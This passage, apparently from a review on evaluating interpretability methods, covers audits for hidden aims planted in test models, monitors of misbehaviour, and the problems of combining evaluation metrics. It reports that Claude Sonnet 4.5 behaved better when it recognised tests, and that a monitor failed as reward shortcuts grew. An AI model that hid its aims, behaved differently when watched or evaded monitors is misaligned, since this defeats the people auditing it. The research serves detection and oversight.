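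The null result has limits too. The predictor could already read the conversation, which may contain most of the useful information. The result also doesn't apply to ablation or steering, because the researchers barred tools that intervene on the model. Using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess.

### How the test model was made

Audit results can differ as much between planted behaviours as between tools. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that nearly all versions of a quirk were about equally strong. Some versions were still much easier than others to detect with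 the four white-box methods tested.

Most test models get their quirk in an extra round of training at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues instead worked the quirk into the original training data, it was often harder to find. It was usually much harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Otherwise, which training methods made the quirk harder to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

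Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suspected that narrow training damages test models. In 80 of the Pando models, they found that chat quality had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's, and a score for how natural the reasoning looked had fallen to 47 percent. They then retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens gained most where general ability recovered most. In 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, general knowledge and the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76.

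The two papers' findings suggest opposite biases in the tests. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often hides a quirk better, so existing tests may overrate the tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that less damaged models can be easier to read, so the tests may sometimes underrate the tools. Both findings can be true, because a quirk's place in training is separate from the damage done to the model.

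A further test by Wang, Bau and Wallace suggests that a general correction is unlikely. They planted biases about a patient's race, gender or age in 163 medical models. All three white-box tools helped an investigator find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the investigator's score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Racial bias was easier to find in models with higher medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to find in models with better chat quality. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, which don't show that general ability itself makes a bias easier or harder to find.

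### What each use needs

The audits measure how useful interpretability methods are for one job, finding a planted behaviour. Methods used for other jobs fail in other ways. The second and third columns of the table are based on reasoning from each job's purpose, and the last column gives the nearest measurement.

| Use | Criteria needed (argued) | Most dangerous failure (argued) | Nearest evidence (measured) |
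|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden aims | Completeness | The investigator misses the aim and reports a clean model | 22 to 51 percent average success in AuditBench, depending on how the target was trained |
| Live monitoring | Few misses, few false alarms, stability on new inputs | The monitor goes quiet when the inputs or the model change | Classifiers built on SAE features mostly did not hold up better on new kinds of data |
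| Repair or steering | Necessity and specificity | The behaviour survives by another route, or the repair breaks something else | Honesty steering produced false confessions |
| Evidence in a safety case | Completeness, and stability across defensible analyses | Readers mistake one analyst's choices for a fact about the model | 73 percent of pairs of circuit statements differed |

How much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim depends on how often the audit catches such aims. Suppose an auditor puts that chance at 20 percent beforehand, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 86.6 percent of hidden aims and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3 percent. If it catches 22.2 percent, the average over all tools on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16 percent. In both cases, the auditor would give management the same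 report. A true but partial explanation can be worse than none if it persuades the auditor to stop looking. But completeness can't be the only criterion, because false leads in AuditBench also caused misses.

Nearly all the conversations a monitor reads are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose it reads a million conversations a day, ten of which contain misbehaviour. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. A monitor doesn't need to identify the cause of misbehaviour, however. A signal that accompanies misbehaviour works as an alarm even if ablating it would change nothing, but it has to keep accompanying misbehaviour on new inputs. The count of suspicious words in Google's training run failed this requirement, because the words became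 rarer while the shortcuts became more common.

Repair, by contrast, needs a signal that causes the behaviour, because removing one that only accompanies it leaves the behaviour in place. The signal must be necessary even with the model's backup mechanisms active, since the repaired model will still have them. The net score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues already combines necessity with damage to other tasks. The readability of a feature's label is only a weak guide to steering. Barez (2026) argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes a system in which subject experts could query a model's behaviour and then order a specific correction.

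A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. Its readers often can't repeat the analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report alone when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR, under terms they expected to change in future reviews. Such readers can't find out whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different result unless the developer tells them. The 73 percent in the table is a reason for developers to report comparisons between analyses, but it isn't an estimate of how much their results would vary, because it comes from Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, in which some of the circuits barely worked.

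None of these audits scored tools on completeness or necessity and then checked whether the higher-scoring tools found more hidden behaviours or made cleaner repairs. Matching criteria to uses in this way is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Whether success on a task is enough

One response is to drop the criteria and measure only how well a method does its intended task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came close to this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). They write that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by reconstruction error and sparsity, and had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected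 classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with new kinds of data, and found that this was mostly false. They now want even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They didn't need a full account of the model, and the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not an SAE. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that such a change happens because the model is less aware of being tested, and not because of a side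 effect of the intervention. The specificity criterion is therefore still needed, since the rise to 8 percent doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted from trying to fully explain networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activity more urgent. Another is a growing number of incidents in which someone has to work out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey doesn't argue that task success is the only test, and the team still studies how models think at several levels of detail.

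Critics object that a task score tends to displace understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post replying to the DeepMind team, argues that interpretability has to compete with black-box methods that take fewer resources, so work survives by outperforming those methods rather than by explaining something. It adds that a text readout meant to monitor a model's thoughts can include thoughts the model never had. Under the original post, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. That exchange is about how to choose research projects, and people on either side could still want a tool tested before relying on it.

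A more serious objection is that success on known cases may not carry over to unknown ones. Nanda and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. Audit results now support this objection. A team that had tried scaffolded text completion only on document-trained models would have thought the method found nearly all hidden behaviours. The tools that helped with planted behaviours also gave no benefit when the behaviours were natural.

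Zhong and colleagues reply that failures carry over better than successes, since a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a real one. This is a reasonable default, but the retrained Pando models weaken it, because some of the logit lens's poor results may reflect damage to the test models. *Would this change your answer?* makes a similar case for its own benchmark. Developers already use these tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model silently suspected a test, and a good score on similar questions that can be checked would be some reason to trust the tools on the others.

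The objection also applies to scores for completeness or necessity, because researchers compute them on known inputs too. But they have one advantage for finding hidden aims, since an audit exercise can reward only the discovery of something its designers planted, while a completeness test can reveal a problem that nobody had described. For example, a search through the indirect-object circuit found combinations of heads for which the circuit and the model behaved quite differently. The test can't show whether the missing part matters for safety, so somebody still has to examine what the model does with it.

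## Whether the scores can be combined into one

Even if every score were trustworthy, anyone who had to pick one explanation method would still need a way to weigh the scores against each other. Take three invented methods, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
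| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

A's explanations are accurate and convincing but leave out most of what the model uses. C's are accurate and fairly complete, but people don't find them convincing. B is middling throughout. No method beats another on all three criteria, and the choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 | A |
| Mean without plausibility | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 | C |
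| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 | B |
| Product of the scores | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.12 | B |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 | A |
| TOPSIS, equal weights | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.40 | B |
| Pareto front | On it | On it | On it | None |
| Completeness of at least 0.70, then highest faithfulness | Fails | 0.70 | 0.80 | C |

### Weights and units

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. Suppose plausibility gets some share of the weight, and faithfulness and completeness split the rest equally. C has the highest mean if plausibility gets less than 14 percent of the weight, B if it gets between 14 and 23 percent, and A if it gets more. Two people who differ only slightly about the importance of plausibility can therefore choose different methods.

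A small change in weights can also change the ranking when the scores are real. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, a program that searches for the explanation method and settings with the best weighted total. In its demonstration, an imaginary physician wants explanations of a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The weights are 2 for faithfulness, 1 for robustness and 0.5 for brevity. On a real diabetes dataset, the attribution method LIME had the highest total, 1.023, when it named one feature, and scored 1.019 when it named three. Lowering the weight on brevity from 0.5 to 0.45 would have put the three-feature version first, and no physician could say which of those two weights is right. Cugny and colleagues sensibly suggest that the physician look at explanations of several lengths before choosing one.

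The ranking by mean score also depends on the units. If someone reported plausibility on a scale from 0 to 0.5, all three plausibility scores would halve and B would have the highest mean, although the explanations would be the same. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because halving the scores on one criterion halves every method's product and leaves their order unchanged. But a product depends on where each scale has its zero, since a score of zero on one criterion makes the product zero regardless of the other scores.

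Some balanced methods can't get the highest weighted mean, whatever the weights. Suppose B scored only 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45. Neither A nor C would beat it on every criterion, and its lowest score would still be higher than either of theirs. But B would overtake A only if completeness had more than 69 percent of the weight, and would overtake C only if plausibility had more weight than completeness, and no set of weights meets both conditions.

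An area under a curve, such as CPR or CMD for circuits, is also a weighted mean, and the spacing of the circuit sizes sets the weights.

### Results that depend on the other candidates

A common remedy for mismatched units is to rescale each criterion so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, but the order of two methods can then depend on which others are included. With A, B and C, the rescaled mean is 0.67 for A and 0.51 for B. A fourth method, D, scores 0.10 on faithfulness and 0.50 on the other two criteria, which makes it worse than B on all three. Including D extends the faithfulness scale, which ran from 0.70 to 0.95, down to 0.10. B's rescaled faithfulness therefore rises from 0 to 0.71, and its mean rises to 0.75. A's mean stays at 0.67, so adding D puts B ahead of A.

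TOPSIS, a rule from management science, also takes its reference points from the candidates. It works as follows:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of all the candidates' squared scores on that criterion, then multiply by the criterion's weight.
2. Build an imaginary best method from the highest value on each criterion, and an imaginary worst method from the lowest.
3. Measure each candidate's straight-line distance to the best (d⁺) and to the worst (d⁻).
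4. Rank the candidates by d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), where higher is better.

Straight-line distance squares each gap, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones. This is why TOPSIS ranks B above A even with equal weights. EDAS, a related rule that measures distances from the average candidate and doesn't square them, ranks A first.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, used TOPSIS and EDAS to combine explanations from LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called ANCHOR. They scored each method on complexity, stability and faithfulness, turned its scores into a single weight, and used those weights to merge the three methods' rankings of input features. They gave the criteria equal weights because they had no basis for any others.

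They mainly wanted the blend never to be the worst on any metric. It usually wasn't, but on one of the three credit datasets the TOPSIS version tied for the worst faithfulness and the EDAS version came last. SHAP had the best stability throughout, so someone who needed stable explanations would have been better off using SHAP alone. Each comparison used at most ten cases per dataset.

Ranks remove the units entirely, and they create the same dependence on the other candidates. Leave C out for a moment. A beats B on faithfulness and plausibility and loses on completeness, so A's ranks add up to 4 and B's to 5. Add two more methods that fall between A and B on completeness and below both on the other criteria, for example:

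| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Plausibility | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 (1st) | 0.30 (4th) | 0.90 (1st) | 6 |
| B | 0.70 (2nd) | 0.70 (1st) | 0.65 (2nd) | 5 |
| E | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.60 (3rd) | 8 |
| F | 0.50 (4th) | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.50 (4th) | 11 |

B is now ahead. With C back in the comparison, it takes three such methods to put B first. A developer could make B win by submitting several weak variants of it.

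Ranks also turn differences of any size into whole steps. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, orders them by mean rank but warns that the gap between two ranks may not be statistically significant. On two of its metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, nearly all the methods were indistinguishable from one another, so ranking them on those metrics would have added noise to the average.

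### Arrow's theorem

No improvement to the ranking formula removes the problem altogether. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voters ranking candidates, and it applies equally to criteria ranking explanation methods. If there are at least three methods and at least two criteria, no rule that works only from the criteria's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of rankings and always produces a consistent overall ranking.
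- If every criterion ranks one method above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two methods depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Using mean ranks violates the third condition, as the example of E and F showed. Deciding each pair of methods by a majority of the criteria satisfies that condition but can violate the first. If three criteria rank three methods as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

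The theorem still allows some comparisons, because the criteria sometimes agree. Schuff and colleagues ranked question-answering systems by five scores, some automatic and one based on people's ratings of usability, and the same system was the best of the real ones on every score. Another system showed the conflict that the theorem is about, ranking fourth among the real systems on the official leaderboard score and third on usability, but last on whether its explanation contained its answer.

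The conditions also apply only to rules that use rankings alone. Scores contain more information, and a weighted mean with fixed weights and fixed scales meets all four conditions when they are restated for scores. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if anyone may stretch or shift each scale independently.

Comparability helps, but different rules for combining scores need different kinds of it. A mean needs comparable differences, so that we can say how much plausibility would make up for losing 0.10 of completeness. Choosing by the lowest score needs comparable levels, so that 0.65 for plausibility is better than 0.30 for completeness. Scores don't meet either requirement just because they run from 0 to 1. For example, a completeness score might be a share of a logit difference and a plausibility score an average of people's ratings, and 0.30 on one scale need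 not be as good as 0.30 on the other.

### Averaging metrics that disagree

Averaging is a problem even within one criterion, because metrics for the same criterion can disagree. The largest test of this was LATEC, a benchmark of models for images and 3D data that Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They scored 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics (11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity) and tested whether the metrics for one criterion agreed about a method's rank more than random rankings would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods, but in only about 27 percent of cases for four others.

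Methods with similar mean ranks can perform very differently on individual metrics. On images, DeepLIFT and an attention-based method called LRP Attention have almost the same mean rank for faithfulness, about 7.5 out of 17. DeepLIFT ranks near the middle on most of the 11 metrics, while LRP Attention ranks first on three and 16th or 17th on three others. Someone who chose LRP Attention for its mean rank could get one of the best methods or one of the worst, depending on which metric suits their purpose.

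Klein and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of a method's ranks next to the mean, and then looking at the individual metrics. They also kept the three criteria separate. An average over all 20 metrics would have given faithfulness 55 percent of the weight, because the benchmark had more metrics for that criterion.

A small spread among the scores doesn't guarantee that a combined score is reliable either. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because all three treat each pixel separately. They therefore favour a scatter of single pixels over one compact region, even though a person would probably find the compact region simpler.

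In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) ran into similar problems with uncertainty attributions, which show how much each input feature contributes to a model's uncertainty instead of its answer. They scored such methods with eight metrics. When they repeated each explanation with different random seeds on wine-quality data, SHAP's feature rankings had almost no correlation between runs (0.005 in one setting), the worst result of the five methods. Yet SHAP scored best on a continuity metric. Averaging the two scores would have made SHAP's stability look ordinary.

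Schiller and colleagues also had two metrics for a single property, whether extra uncertainty in an input shows up in the attribution. The two were almost uncorrelated, and the researchers conclude that the metrics capture complementary aspects of the property. That may be right, but the metrics would also be uncorrelated if one were broken, and one metric's ranking of the methods varied almost at random from one image to the next.

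The version of a metric can affect the combined result. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) averages standardised scores over four metrics that compare attributions with reference annotations. On synthetic 3D data, switching between "soft" and "hard" versions of the metrics changed which type of annotation best matched two attribution methods.

### Pareto fronts

A Pareto front needs no weights. A method is on the front unless some other method is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This safely removes methods like D, but it leaves A, B and C, and adding criteria usually leaves more methods on the front.

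Schuff and colleagues proposed leaderboards made of successive fronts. Every system on the first front shares first place. Removing those systems leaves a new front, whose systems share second place, and so on. With six kinds of human rating and 15 systems, eight systems shared first place and six shared second. The first group included a system ranked 63rd on the official leaderboard and a dummy system that gave random answers along with the correct supporting sentences. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that using too many criteria can put every system on one front, and that a developer can reach the first front by optimising a single score.

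*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) notes that an individual explanation can be on the Pareto front and still be useless, because it does very well on one objective and badly on another. The paper proposes choosing from the front with a combined ranking, which brings back the problems with using ranks.

Fronts are more informative when the criteria don't conflict much. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods for explaining models that work on networks of linked items, such as financial transactions. On most tasks, two gradient-based methods, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, did best on both faithfulness and compactness. But the two metrics are closely related, because both involve changing features in order, starting with the top-ranked. Compactness is the number of changes needed to flip the prediction, and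 the faithfulness metric checks whether the output falls faster than it does when features are changed in random order.

When Nerini and colleagues added running time as a criterion, the front did not settle which method to use. Integrated Gradients was sometimes very slightly more faithful than Input×Gradient, but could take 100 times as long or more. They recommend Input×Gradient for most purposes, which reflects a judgement that the small gain in faithfulness is usually not worth the extra time.

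### One test that fails if any part fails

Researchers can test all the parts of an explanation together instead of combining their scores afterwards. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described such a test for SAEs in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The test uses each feature's explanation to predict when the feature is active, rebuilds the model's activity from those predictions, and measures how much worse the model then predicts text.

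In the earlier example, an SAE raised a model's loss from 2.5 to 2.9 and so recovered 95 percent of the loss. If activations predicted from its labels raise the loss to 4.5, the SAE and its labels together recover only 75 percent. Bad labels, missing features and poor reconstruction all raise the final loss, so the combined score counts each error by how much it harms prediction. Comparing the two stages shows that the SAE adds 0.4 to the loss and the labels add another 1.6.

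This solves the problem of comparability for faithfulness and completeness, but not for plausibility. As with natural language autoencoders, the text could be a code that no person can read. The test also has weights built in, because it averages over ordinary text. A missing feature that matters only on very rare tokens would barely change the average, even if it triggers dangerous behaviour. Safety work would require running the test separately on the inputs that matter.

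### When a score becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Combining scores can make this worse, because a developer can raise the total by improving whichever criterion is easiest. Under the simple mean, C would overtake A if C's plausibility rose from 0.20 to just above 0.60. Rewriting C's explanations in a more persuasive style might be enough, even if they became no more accurate.

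In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Jennifer Hsia and colleagues greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or its explanations on ordinary test inputs. Both metrics are calculated by giving the model incomplete text. A model that responds differently to such text can stay confident when it receives only the rationale and lose confidence when the rationale is missing, which raises both scores. A rival set of metrics, EVAL-X, was meant to prevent explanation methods from giving away the answer through their choice of words, but Hsia and colleagues inflated its scores with a simple method that does this.

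Scores can also become less meaningful without deliberate cheating. Schuff and colleagues found that a leaderboard score's correlations with human ratings fell over successive 12-month windows, from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. This fits Goodhart's law, but they had ratings for only ten real systems, so each window covered few of them.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using a slate of metrics, partly because a slate is harder to game. It cites the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for awarding bonuses. The advice works only if the metrics have different weaknesses. Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores together because both metrics depend on incomplete text, so reporting both offers little protection against gaming.

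A combined score is least reliable as evidence of good explanations when a method optimises it directly. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) introduces a metric that combines sufficiency with a penalty for size, and a method that generates explanations to maximise that metric. A high score for such a method shows that the optimisation worked, so the method needs a separate test of whether its explanations are good.

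Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran separate tests of this sort. He trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections, and rewarded it for increasing

w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of connections left out of K, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is a target. The first part rewards small circuits. The second penalises the agent only if faithfulness falls below the target, and λ is large enough to make the target almost a strict minimum.

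Khadka then checked whether the circuits were artefacts of the reward. The circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier researchers had identified, for example 7 of 7 for choosing a pronoun and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. Ablating a circuit destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it.

The comparison with earlier findings is the most independent check, because people found those components without using the reward. But it doesn't penalise a circuit for including extra parts. The pronoun circuit had 628 connections, while ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.94 with 67. The other two checks use the same faithfulness score as the reward, so any distortion in that score would affect them too.

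*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes an easier precaution. Anyone who publishes a metric would fill in a card stating its assumptions, its known failures, and how a method could score highly without improving the quality the metric is meant to measure. The card for comprehensiveness, for example, could describe a model that recognises incomplete text. The cards would warn users only about exploits that someone has already thought of.

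### A single score, a profile or thresholds

The best argument for a single score is that some decisions can't be made without one. AutoXAI and Khadka's agent each compare far more candidates than a person could inspect. Publishing the formula also shows how the measures were weighted, a judgement that might otherwise go unstated, and lets others try different weights. The argument is strongest when the intended use sets an exchange rate between the measures. If every false lead takes an auditor two hours and every missed fault takes a known number of hours to repair, both errors can be counted in hours and added up. No such rate exists between plausibility and completeness in a search for hidden aims, since a convincing explanation doesn't make up for a missed aim.

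A profile, which lists all the scores, works well for a published comparison whose readers have different purposes. An engineer who needs complete explanations and a designer who needs clear ones can use the same table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that no single metric should count as authoritative and that researchers should report disagreements between metrics. But with a profile, readers still have to choose a method themselves, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best. Developers could limit this by stating before the tests which scores matter for the intended use.

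Thresholds fit safety decisions better because they don't let a strength compensate for a dangerous weakness. An auditor looking for hidden aims might require a completeness of at least 0.70 and then choose C, the most faithful method that qualifies. A company writing explanations for customers might require a plausibility of at least 0.60, judged by how well people understand the explanation, and then choose A, the most faithful method that qualifies. Someone who needs at least 0.60 on every measure would have to choose B. If people fix the thresholds in advance, adding a weak method can't reverse the order of two others.

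Thresholds are hard to set. B scores exactly at the auditor's threshold, so a measurement error of 0.01 could exclude it. Even a natural-looking threshold can mislead. In the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, a random explanation should score about 0.5 on faithfulness, but ties count as failures, so a method can score below 0.5 without being worse than random. They advise users to check faithfulness and compactness again on their own data, starting with 50 to 100 cases and using at least 200 before relying on a method in production.

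Khadka set a separate target for each behaviour, just below the best faithfulness that the available connections allowed, because a single target would have been impossible for some behaviours and trivial for others. This is fair for comparing search methods, but a threshold for a safety decision has to be based on the harm a miss could do, even if no method can reach it. If an audit requires a completeness of 0.80, the auditor learns that none of A, B and C is good enough, whereas ranking them by their mean scores would still put one first.
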